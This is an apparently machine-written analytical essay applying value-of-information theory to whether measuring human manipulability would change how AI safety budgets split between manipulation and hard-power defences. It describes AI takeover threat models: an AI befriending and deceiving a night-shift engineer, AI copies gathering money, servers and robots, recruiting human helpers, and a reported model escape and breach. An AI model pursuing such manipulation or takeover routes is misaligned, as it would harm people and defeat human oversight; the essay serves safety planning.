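# When measuring human manipulability would not change how AI safety effort is divided

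## What it takes for a finding to change a decision

Some AI safety work concerns the possibility that a very capable AI system takes control away from people, with catastrophic results. The system could do this by getting people to hand over access, money or authority. It could also use hard power, meaning any way of taking control that does not depend on changing minds, such as cyber intrusion, weapons, robots, computing power or wealth.

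Manipulation means getting people to act against their interests or their considered judgement by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses. Most experiments measure persuasion, which includes both manipulation and honest argument. Manipulability is how far and how reliably a capable AI could get people, including those who hold power, to do what it wants.

An AI system might spend three weeks befriending a night-shift engineer at a data centre, then warn that a colleague will wreck the servers unless the engineer opens an outside connection at once. A defence against manipulation might combine a monitor that scans such conversations and alerts a supervisor with training that helps staff recognise an invented emergency. In a defence against hard power, a security team finds and repairs the flaws through which the system could open the connection by itself, so the engineer's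 state of mind doesn't matter.

Manipulation defences and hard-power defences both use money and skilled people, so a planner with a fixed safety budget has to choose the split, meaning the share that goes to manipulation defences. Measuring how manipulable people are helps with this decision only if some result the planner might get would lead to a different split.

### The value of information

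Decision theorists have had a way to calculate this since about 1960. One of its inventors, Robert Schlaifer, was a scholar of classical Greek who came to statistics because Harvard Business School's only statistician had retired, as Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis*. Schlaifer read the field's classics on his own and concluded that uncertainty should be studied together with the business decisions that such study was supposed to serve. The mathematician Howard Raiffa joined him in this work.

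Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, start from the acts a decision maker is considering, the states of the world that might hold, a number for how good each act would be in each state, and a probability for each state. The value of information is then the expected improvement in the decision from learning something before making it. If the decision maker could learn the true state for certain, the improvement is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

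EVPI = E[max over a of U(a,s)] − max over a of E[U(a,s)]

Here a is an act, s is a state, U(a,s) is how good the act is in that state, and E is an average that weights each state by its probability. In the first term the planner picks the best act after learning the state, while in the second the planner has to pick the act with the best average without knowing the state.

The best-known illustration of the idea comes from a 1966 article by Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. A clairvoyant offers to reveal an uncertain quantity for a fee. No survey, experiment or expert can do better than a clairvoyant, so no study of that quantity can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine against which engineers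 judge real ones.

Real studies make mistakes. Their worth is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI. Writing z for the study's result,

EVSI = E over z of { max over a of E[U(a,s) given z] } − max over a of E[U(a,s)]

The planner sees the result, revises the probabilities and then chooses. The expected gain from doing this, called the expected value of sample information (EVSI), can never exceed the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). *Value of Information*, Gross's lecture slides for engineering students, gives the example of an investor whose best choice without advice returns 580 on average. A perfect forecaster would raise the average return to 1,000, so EVPI is 420. An economist with a mixed record would raise it to 822, so the EVSI of the economist's forecast is 242.

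### When even perfect information is worth nothing

Let a′ be the option with the best average, which the planner would pick today. EVPI then equals the average, over all the states, of the gap between the best option in that state and a′. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this gap the opportunity loss. It cannot be negative, because a′ cannot beat the best option in any state. An average of numbers that are never negative is zero only if every one of them is zero, so EVPI is zero only if a′ is best, or tied for best, in every state the planner thinks possible. Conversely, if one option is best in every state, the planner picks it now and would pick it again after learning the true state, so EVPI is zero.

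An option is dominant if it is at least as good as the others in every state the planner thinks possible. A planner with a dominant option gains nothing from finding out which state holds, even if they had no idea beforehand.

### Two programmes

In an example with invented numbers, a planner can fund either a manipulation programme or a hard-power programme, but not both. The manipulation programme cuts the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points if people are highly manipulable and by 1 point if they are not. The hard-power programme cuts it by 2 points either way.

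Let p be the probability the planner assigns to people being highly manipulable. The manipulation programme then cuts the risk by 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p points on average, which equals 2 when p is 50%. That is the decision threshold, where the planner would switch options. Raiffa and Schlaifer call such a point the "breakeven value". With perfect information, the planner cuts the risk by 3 points when manipulability is high and 2 when it is low, or 2 + p on average.

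| Belief in high manipulability | Hard-power programme cuts | Best choice now | Average cut now | Average cut with perfect information | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | hard power | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 2 | either | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 2 | manipulation | 2.9 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| any | 3.5 | hard power | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

Choosing the wrong programme loses exactly 1 point in either state, so in the first three rows EVPI equals the chance that today's choice is wrong. It is highest when the planner's belief is at the threshold and falls on either side. In the last row, the hard-power programme beats the manipulation programme even in the state that most favours the latter, so the planner's belief doesn't affect the choice.

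These values also limit how much is worth spending on a study. Suppose the money for a perfect study would otherwise buy defences that cut the risk by 0.3 points. The study is then worth funding for a planner at 50% but not for one at 20%. Comparing the value of information across different decisions can mislead when the decision maker is risk-averse. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that two standard measures of that value, the gain in expected utility and the most worth paying for the information, are guaranteed to rank sources the same way across decisions only if utility is linear. A planner who cares only about the probability of catastrophe meets that condition when measuring everything in points of risk.

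Manipulability is a matter of degree. The two-state version leaves out that EVPI depends less on how uncertain the planner is than on where the threshold falls within the range of possible scores. If manipulability is scored from 0 to 1, and the manipulation programme cuts the risk by 1 point plus twice the score, against 2 points for hard power as before, the manipulation programme is the better choice above a threshold of 0.5. A planner who thinks every score from 0 to 0.4 equally likely is quite uncertain, yet EVPI is zero because no possible score crosses the threshold. If the range extends to 0.6, a sixth of it lies above the threshold, but only just above, and EVPI is about 0.017 points. If it extends to 1, EVPI is 0.25 points.

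### A case of almost no value

Knowing a charity's exact cost-effectiveness can be worth almost nothing to a funder. GiveWell, which evaluates charities and directs donations, uses GiveDirectly's cash transfers to poor households as a yardstick. The other charities it supports, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, have to look about ten times as cost-effective. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* (Nolan, 2022) estimates the value of knowing GiveDirectly's exact cost-effectiveness when dividing money among these charities. Getting this information would be worthwhile only if the funding at stake were at least 7 trillion times the cost of getting it.

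Nolan treated GiveDirectly's effects as uncertain. But money would move only if GiveDirectly turned out to be better than the current estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, which is very unlikely in Nolan's model.

A commenter on the post agreed that GiveDirectly was almost certainly not the better buy, and called the objection minor, but said that the 7 trillion figure "rang alarm bells". The commenter was worried about confusing confidence inside an argument with confidence outside it. Alexander (2010) draws this distinction in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. A model may assign an event a minute probability, but a person relying on the model should also allow for the chance that it is wrong. That allowance should be fairly large here, because some of the uncertainties in *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell’s GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, which supplied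 the inputs, are guesses made with a forecaster's help when there was too little information for anything better.

The two-programme example shows how much this can matter. If a model puts the chance of high manipulability at one in a trillion (again an illustrative number) and the hard-power programme is worth 2 points, EVPI is a trillionth of a point. If the planner thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and would in that case fall back on a belief of 50%, the planner's overall belief should be about 0.5%. EVPI is then 0.005 points, which is still small but five billion times the model's figure. The direction of Nolan's conclusion stays the same after this sort of correction, but the figures in the trillions no longer hold. Similarly, when a planner finds dominance in a model, EVPI is exactly zero only for the states that somebody thought to include.

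It also holds only for the options on the list. GiveWell pays for research on GiveDirectly, though not to estimate the figure that Nolan considered more precisely. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* reports that it made 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million in all, to gather information for later funding decisions, and that it recently funded GiveDirectly to pilot three variations meant to increase the economic impact of its cash transfers. A successful pilot would add a better option. If the last row of the table included a third programme that cut the risk by 4 points when people are highly manipulable and by nothing otherwise, hard power would no longer be the best option in both cases. At a 50% belief that people are highly manipulable, EVPI would then rise from zero to 0.25 points.

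GiveWell assesses the value of trials in the same way as the two-programme example. In *How does research affect philanthropy?*, Brown considers a trial that costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of a favourable result. Such a result would move $10 million a year, for ten years, from programmes ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers to one that is eleven times as cost-effective. Before any discounting, the expected gain equals the good done by $30 million in cash transfers. Spending the $2 million directly on the existing programmes would do as much good as $20 million in cash transfers. The trial is therefore worth running by a modest margin, but it would not be if the chance of a favourable result were below 20%.

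### An answer can matter and change nothing

A finding can greatly change an estimate of the danger without changing the best decision. People who want to know how manipulable humans are often have a good reason, since the answer affects how much danger there is. But suppose, for illustration, that in the last row of the table the risk of catastrophe before any spending is 20% if people are highly manipulable and 8% if they are not. Finding out which is true would change the planner's forecast a great deal, but the planner would fund the hard-power programme either way, leaving a risk of 16.5% or 4.5%. Within each state, the risk before spending is the same for both programmes, so it cancels out when the planner compares them and doesn't affect EVPI, which depends only on the differences between options.

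Howard's 1966 article demonstrates this with a company bidding for a contract. The company does not know its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Both affect its profit. Without further information, its best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add 1/96 to that, and learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, yet knowing it is worth 27 times as much. Howard's explanation is that a company that knows the rival bid can decide whether to win the contract by bidding just below it. Knowing its own cost keeps the company out of contracts that would lose money, but gives it no control over whether it wins.

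In the article, learning both quantities adds 29/96, more than the 28/96 total from learning each separately. A question that is worth nothing alone can therefore gain value once another has been answered. Suppose, in a last illustrative variant, that the hard-power programme is equally likely to cut the risk by 5 points or by 1.5, independently of manipulability, and that the planner assigns a 50% probability to high manipulability. Hard power averages 3.25 points, which beats the manipulation programme even at its best, so learning about manipulability alone is worth zero. Learning how well the hard-power programme works is worth 0.25 points, and learning both is worth 0.375, because manipulability becomes worth knowing if the hard-power programme cuts the risk by only 1.5 points.

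Planners have applied this kind of reasoning to adversaries before. In *A Value for Information*, an article since released by the CIA, Oldham asks whether the United States would gain more from knowing the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles or of Soviet missile interceptors, because the answer helps determine which intelligence systems to buy. There appears to be no published calculation of this sort for human manipulability. The *Value of information* page on the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, lists a 2022 study of how much accurate forecasts of AI's arrival matter for the timing of spending on AI risk, but nothing on manipulability. Much of the disagreement between the existing arguments is about which row of the table describes the planner's situation.

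## The view that measuring manipulability would redirect effort

People who want research first think AI safety planners are in much the same position as the planner at 50% in the two-programme example. These planners could easily be funding the wrong defence, and could find that out from a good study. The argument starts from how little evidence anyone has for their present belief about manipulability.

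### Beliefs that evidence could move

In *The Moral Value of Information*, Askell (2017) compares an untested coin with one that has been tossed a million times and landed heads about half the time. The best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, but five heads in a row would raise it noticeably for the first and hardly at all for the second. Askell calls a belief resilient if its holder doesn't expect new evidence to change it much, and argues that information is generally worth more where beliefs are less resilient.

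In Askell's main example, a doctor can prescribe one of two well-tested drugs, which add five years of life on average, or a new drug that has had a single trial. The new drug is equally likely to add two years or ten, so it averages six and the doctor prescribes it. If a second trial settled which it was, the doctor could go back to the old drugs if the new one added only two years, which would raise the average to 7.5. Treatment costs $100 per patient and the trial costs $5,000, which would add 300 years of life if spent on the new drug instead. The trial therefore makes up for those lost years after 200 patients (Askell writes 2,000, but the correct figure is 200). Another trial of the old drugs would add almost nothing.

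Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that two planners both put the chance of high manipulability at 20% and would switch to the manipulation programme at 50%, as before. The first planner knows a large body of relevant research, so one more study could move the estimate only to 15% or 25%. That study is worth nothing, because hard power stays the better choice either way. The second planner has little evidence, and the same study has a one-in-four chance of raising the estimate to 65% and would otherwise lower it to 5%. At 65%, the manipulation programme cuts the risk by 2.3 points, compared with 2 for hard power, so the study is worth a quarter of the 0.3-point difference, or 0.075 points.

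The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 0.2 points for both planners, because both would learn the same thing from it. Low resilience brings the value of a real study closer to this upper limit but doesn't raise the limit. If the hard-power programme cut the risk by 3.5 points, the study would have no value to either planner, however little they knew.

Beliefs about manipulability seem easy to change with new evidence. Google DeepMind calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent", and OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. Researchers also disagree about how much experiments on ordinary persuasion reveal about people who guard servers or hold office.

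Askell adds that exploring is most worthwhile when people can use the answer many times and when getting it takes few resources and little delay. Planners set budgets repeatedly, so they could reuse a finding about manipulability. But manipulability depends partly on what AI systems can do, so a measurement made with one generation of systems may be too low for the next. Delay is a bigger problem for the research-first view, because people shouldn't stop to gather information "when cars are driving towards you", as Askell puts it. Planners can reduce the harm from delay by funding both defences while the study runs.

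### What a wrong split would waste

The work that OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe suggests that a planner who divided effort badly between countering persuasion and preventing model theft would find it difficult to reassign staff. OpenAI deals with persuasion by setting rules for model behaviour, banning the use of its products for political campaigning, investigating influence operations, and supporting standards and laws that help people see where content came from. Google DeepMind protects its models against theft with penetration tests, background checks, sandboxes and teams that hunt for intruders around the clock. A specialist in influence operations cannot easily take over from a penetration tester. Money can move from one kind of defence to the other within a year, but much of the experience and many of the working relationships it paid for would be lost.

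The case for measuring manipulability is stronger when the budget is large, because a study costs the same however much spending it guides. Suppose that knowing more about manipulability would increase what a budget achieves by 2% on average. That is worth $200,000 to a planner with $10 million and $20 million to one with $1 billion, so only the second should consider paying $5 million for the study. Askell makes the same argument with the number of patients in place of the size of the budget.

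Planners can also divide effort between programmes instead of choosing only one. If they can divide it in any proportion, almost any finding would justify a small change in the split, although that change may bring very little benefit.

### How two developers classify the risk

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that explain which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given level. In principle, a measurement can therefore redirect effort directly, and OpenAI's experience with cyber capabilities suggests that this can happen. In August 2026 the company announced that its upcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its framework. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting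 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the assessment of Astra, because the breach could also have prompted these changes, since nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

OpenAI no longer has a comparable trigger for persuasion. The first version of its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, had a Critical level for persuasion too. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would reach that level if its content could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief that went against their interests.

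The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. Under this version, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm could be severe in a plausible scenario.
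- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not specify which of the five they fail. It added that many of them need solutions at the level of society. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory matter instead of a core risk. Mowshowitz agreed that much of the problem calls for a response from society, but did not accept that this excused OpenAI.

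Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, in September 2025, when it added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2025) said that the addition put into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative said that the company had developed new tests with human participants. The company has since linked a published study of manipulation to this part of the framework.

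Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the latest on the company's list in July, appears to be the one now in force. It keeps the manipulation level but marks it as exploratory. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and no replacement seems to be public yet. OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds on September 1, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

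OpenAI has published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It considers manipulation better handled by measures such as monitoring after release than by testing models beforehand.

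### Different estimates or different tools

The companies' stated reasons suggest that their disagreement does not come from different views of how easy people are to manipulate. If it did, experiments could help to settle it. Neither company justifies its choice with an estimate of manipulability, and they have similar views about which tools suit the problem. OpenAI wants societal solutions, and Google DeepMind argues against very costly security for manipulative models because the harm would come more slowly and social defences are viable.

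The companies differ mainly in what they require before including a risk in their frameworks. OpenAI leaves out harms that are neither immediate nor beyond repair. Google DeepMind has no such rule and asks whether a capability could add to expected harm on a severe scale. Two people who agreed exactly about manipulability could therefore still classify it differently.

Some findings could still change OpenAI's classification, and would be more likely to if they showed that manipulation can do severe harm that is either immediate or irreversible. Suppose an experiment showed that an AI system could get a third of bank officers to make an unauthorised transfer within an hour. That harm would be fast and hard to undo, and OpenAI would find it difficult to maintain that persuasion fails its criteria. If an experiment instead showed that a conversation with an AI shifts political attitudes by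 twelve points on a scale rather than six, OpenAI could accept the result and still say that the remedy lies with society.

A change in a model's classification might also redirect less effort than it seems to. Google DeepMind recommends the same security against theft for models that reach its capability levels for manipulation, cyberattacks, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model already protected because of its cyber capabilities would get no extra security for being manipulative. It would still need safeguards aimed at manipulation, and the company would have to review them before releasing the model.

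Both companies also classify manipulation mainly as something that people do with AI. Google DeepMind lists it under misuse, as a GovAI researcher points out in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and addresses AI systems that escape human control under a separate heading. OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions AI systems that trick people for their own ends under "long-range autonomy", an area that OpenAI studies but does not yet track. This is the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". The AI system that befriends the night-shift engineer would belong in this area, so OpenAI could take a finding about that engineer seriously without restoring its persuasion category.

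### What a real calculation would need

A planner would need to know how effort is now split between manipulation defences and hard-power defences before improving on that split. Neither company's framework gives a budget or a headcount for either. The 20% extra computing that OpenAI uses goes to monitoring a model's activity in general, and no figure shows how much of it addresses each threat.

Researchers have begun to build models that could supply some of the other numbers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk from the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how much each number would rise given an AI system's score on a relevant test, and a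 simulation combines their answers into a range for the total risk. The researchers intend the method to cover manipulation and loss of control, but have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, which may exclude some campaigns to sway public opinion.

With invented numbers, the inputs for one way of manipulating a company's staff might be as follows.

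| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| AI systems or people that would try | 4 |
| Attempts by each in a year | 5 |
| Chance of reaching someone with access | 50% |
| Chance of persuading that person | 10% |
| Chance that nobody notices in time | 20% |
| Damage if the attempt succeeds | $2 billion |

Twenty attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, give an expected loss of $400 million. If the chance of persuading the person is 30%, the loss is $1.2 billion. Manipulability makes a large difference to the risk, but that isn't yet a reason to change how safety effort is divided.

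The planner also needs to know how much each defence would achieve for the money. Suppose a monitoring system would halve the chance that nobody notices, and that spending the same sum on repairing software flaws would prevent $300 million of losses a year from hard-power attacks. Monitoring would save $200 million a year if the chance of persuasion is 10% and $600 million if it is 30%, so it is the better choice whenever the chance is above 15%. If 10% and 30% are equally likely, the planner should choose monitoring, which saves $400 million on average. Knowing the true chance before choosing would raise the average to $450 million, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is $50 million a year. If the repairs saved $700 million, EVPI would be zero, because repairs would be the better choice at either chance.

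Murray and colleagues' method estimates risk. The planner would have to add the effect of each defence, a probability for each possible level of manipulability, and some idea of how accurate a study would be. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty and testing those further. This could mislead a planner deciding how to divide effort, since in Howard's bidding example the value of an answer depended much more on what the company could do with it than on how uncertain the quantity was.

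*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to describe the field's unsolved problems. There is no consensus on which kind of model suits which AI risk. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified, and the number of possible links between pairs of inputs rises from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

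The independence assumption could matter a lot for manipulation, because a system that is good at persuading an engineer may also be good at keeping the engineer quiet. Suppose that half the systems in the example persuade 20% of the time and go unnoticed 40% of the time, while the other half never do either. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but the expected loss is $800 million a year, twice the original figure.

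Precise inputs may not always be necessary. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends placing likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when there is little historical data. In the example, learning only that the chance of persuasion lies between 10% and 100% would not settle the choice, because the planner switches at 15%. If repairing the flaws saved $20 million, the planner would switch at 1%, and the same band would settle the choice.

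Jackson and colleagues find fault with every source of data that could fill in the table. Benchmarks are better at showing that a capability exists than how likely or harmful its use would be. Incident records often fail to show what AI contributed, and experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. The workshop dealt with cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control, and did not treat manipulation as a separate risk. But Jackson and colleagues also point out that as AI becomes part of ordinary operations, it will get harder to find out what people could have done without it, and that experiments with recruited participants may become the only way to estimate the difference AI makes. The same difficulty would apply to the chance of persuasion in the table, which gives planners who need that number a reason to start measuring soon.

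## The view that hard power is enough, whatever people are like

If an AI system could take control without fooling anyone, a planner might not need to know how easy people are to fool. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could do this. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, not subtly manipulating people.

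### Outnumbered by AI of human ability

Karnofsky assumes that AI systems are coordinating to overthrow humanity and asks only whether they could succeed. In the main argument, each system can do roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer.

Training the first such system might take 10³⁰ computing operations, while running one copy might take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money as engineers, scientists and traders, rent more hardware with it, and find ways to run more copies on each machine, until there were billions of them.

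Karnofsky thinks that switching off servers would make a takeover harder but wouldn't prevent it, because the AI systems would need only a modest amount of property safe from shutdown. Human allies could rent servers and buildings in their own names. The systems could also make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work, or defend territory with drones that people had already put under AI control. From such a base they could make money, develop weapons and build robots until they could overpower everyone else. Keeping human-level AI to a few machines wouldn't remove the danger either, since a single system could hack into enough servers to copy itself and then rent more.

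Later estimates of the hardware suggest a somewhat smaller population. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in 2025 that the company could deploy about 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions using efficient open models (*Economic impact of AI*). Even 33 million is far more than any army or company employs. But a large workforce is powerful only if it can divide up the work, and another Epoch AI report, from July 2026, argues that difficulty doing so could limit how much millions of virtual researchers achieve.

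### Helpers who need not be fooled

The AI systems in this story could win human allies without manipulating them. Karnofsky lists manipulation and deception among the ways to win allies, but also threats and "genuine promises", such as an offer to treat helpers better once the AI systems are in charge. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), similarly lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion. Threats count as manipulation here because they are a form of pressure, but payment and honest offers do not. Payment draws on wealth, a form of hard power, and can work on people who are impossible to deceive.

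How far payment can replace deception depends on how many people the system can approach. Suppose it needs one helper, that 1% of people would help for money, and that deception would win over another 4%. After approaching 50 people, it has a 92% chance of finding a helper if it uses both money and deception, and a 39% chance if it uses money alone. After approaching 500, the chance is above 99% either way. However, anyone who refuses might raise the alarm, so a system that has to stay hidden may be able to approach only a few people. Its skill at deceiving them then matters much more.

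Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, thinks an AI would need persuasion to cause human extinction. He and two colleagues studied how an AI might use nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or powerful greenhouse gases to do it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four requirements: the aim of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep going without people.

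Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that already had control could demand that some people kill others or build weapons for it. This is a good account of what could happen after a takeover, but it doesn't explain how the AI gained control. Vermeer's team also considered only extinction, while Karnofsky counts it as defeat even if people are alive but contained. If a takeover needs both persuasion and physical control, hard power isn't enough and the planner needs a different model.

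### Many ways to take control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats manipulation as one useful ability among several. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the six "cognitive superpowers" that might matter most to an AI seeking control of the world.

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | making itself more intelligent |
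| Strategizing | reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | escaping human control and winning support |
| Hacking | escaping human control and stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | creating military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | making money to spend on a takeover |

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. Social manipulation and hacking both offer a way to escape, so an AI that was bad at one could use the other. An AI with strong research skills might also develop the social skills it lacked.

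The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer facing a person to a person facing a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant facing a mouse might be a better comparison. The objection applies less to Karnofsky's argument, which relies on the number of AI systems and the resources they gather.

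Carlsmith describes eleven factors that could help an AI gain power, including secrecy, computing power, money, automated infrastructure and the capacity to destroy. Only two of them, human labour and social influence, are mainly about people. Human labour matters less as factories, vehicles and weapons become automated, because an AI can control these without a workforce. RAND has warned that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But Carlsmith offers the list partly to show how much could go wrong for the AI. Hacking has to get past the defences in place at the time, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and research needs laboratories and time.

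All this makes it plausible that hard power could be enough for a catastrophe, but it does not follow that a planner can ignore manipulation. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* starts from a very similar picture and concludes almost the opposite, that if several pathways could each be enough, people who want to control AI have to deal with them all. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* names social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as capabilities that could each make an AI dangerous even if it were not superintelligent in general.

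### Two routes and one budget

Manipulation and hard power are alternative routes if each would be enough for catastrophe without the other. A small model, which will be called the two-route model, shows what this means for the split. Let x be the share of the budget that goes to manipulation defences. Then

risk = a·exp(−kx) + b·exp(−k(1 − x))

Here a is the risk from manipulation if nobody defends against it, b is the same for hard power, and k measures how much the whole budget can reduce risk. Spending on either route has diminishing returns, because each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. All the values below are illustrative. If k is 3, spending the whole budget on one route cuts its risk by 95%.

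At the best split, the two remaining risks are equal. If one were larger, moving a little money towards it would remove more risk there than it added on the other side. Setting them equal gives

best x = 1/2 + ln(a/b) / (2k)

If the formula gives a negative number, the best x is zero, and if it gives more than one, the best x is one.

Suppose b is 10 percentage points and k is 3. If a study finds that a is 5 points, manipulation defences should get 38% of the budget. If it finds that a is 15 points, they should get 57%. The finding changes the best split even though hard power is enough for catastrophe in both cases. This example does not show how much the planner loses by getting the split wrong.

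The finding still matters if the hard-power threat is more serious. If b is 40 points, the best shares are 15% and 34%. Hard-power defences get more money than before, but the gap between the two shares is still about 18 percentage points because raising b lowers both by the same amount. Karnofsky's argument is a reason to think b is high. On its own, it supports spending more on hard-power defences whatever the study finds, but the amount should still depend on the finding.

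The gap starts to close only when one of the shares reaches zero. The share for manipulation defences is zero when a is no greater than b·exp(−k), the hard-power risk that would remain if hard-power defences got the whole budget. The first dollar for manipulation defences would then do no more good than the last dollar spent on hard power. The planner will give everything to hard power regardless of the finding only if this condition holds for every value of a that the planner thinks possible. With b at 10 points, the best shares are as follows.

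| k | Risk cut if one route gets everything | Hard-power risk left if it gets everything | Best manipulation share if a = 1 | If a = 5 | If a = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.5 points | 12% | 38% | 57% |
| 2 | 86% | 1.4 points | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 1 | 63% | 3.7 points | 0% | 15% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 6.1 points | 0% | 0% | 91% |

If a can only be 1 or 5 points, everything should go to hard power in both cases as long as k is below 0.69, which means the whole budget could cut the hard-power risk by no more than half. Measuring manipulability would then not change the split.

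A small k doesn't always support the view, though, because a budget that can achieve little is best concentrated on the larger risk. If a might also be 15 points, the finding could move almost the entire budget from one side to the other, as the last row shows.

### When hard power almost always works

Adding the risk from manipulation to the risk from hard power is a good approximation of the total only when both are small, because the sum double-counts the cases where both would succeed. People are safe only when both routes fail. If the routes are independent, a defence against manipulation is therefore less useful when hard power is likely to succeed anyway.

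Suppose takeover attempts by hard power succeed 90% of the time. Cutting the success rate of manipulation from 50% to 10% then raises the chance of safety from 5% to 9%, a gain of 4 points. If hard power succeeds only 10% of the time, the same cut raises the chance of safety from 45% to 81%, a gain of 36 points. Resistance to manipulation can make a difference only when hard power fails, which happens nine times as often in the second case.

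Suppose hard power succeeds 90% of the time and manipulation 50%. A programme that cut the success of hard power by 40 points would raise the chance of safety by 20 points, while one that cut the success of manipulation by 40 points would raise it by 4. With equal cuts, the hard-power programme remains the better choice unless manipulation succeeds more than 90% of the time, so a planner choosing between the two could ignore a finding that moved the estimate for manipulation from 50% to 80%. This is the best support that the idea that hard power is enough gives to the view that measuring manipulability would not change how safety effort is divided.

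However, defences against hard power also add little if manipulation almost always succeeds. The two defences are complements: each is worth more when the other is strong. Progress against hard power therefore makes dealing with manipulation more important. In the example, cutting the success rate of hard power from 90% to 10% makes the manipulation programme nine times as valuable.

When the planner can divide the budget freely, the exact calculation doesn't change the best split in the two-route model. It is still best to leave the two risks equal, and the condition for spending everything on defences against hard power is the same. Both results also hold if the AI takes whichever route is more likely to work, since the planner then wants neither route to be easier than the other. With k at 3, even if hard power were certain to succeed against an undefended world, manipulation defences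 should get almost nothing if a is 5 points but 18% of the budget if a is 15 points.

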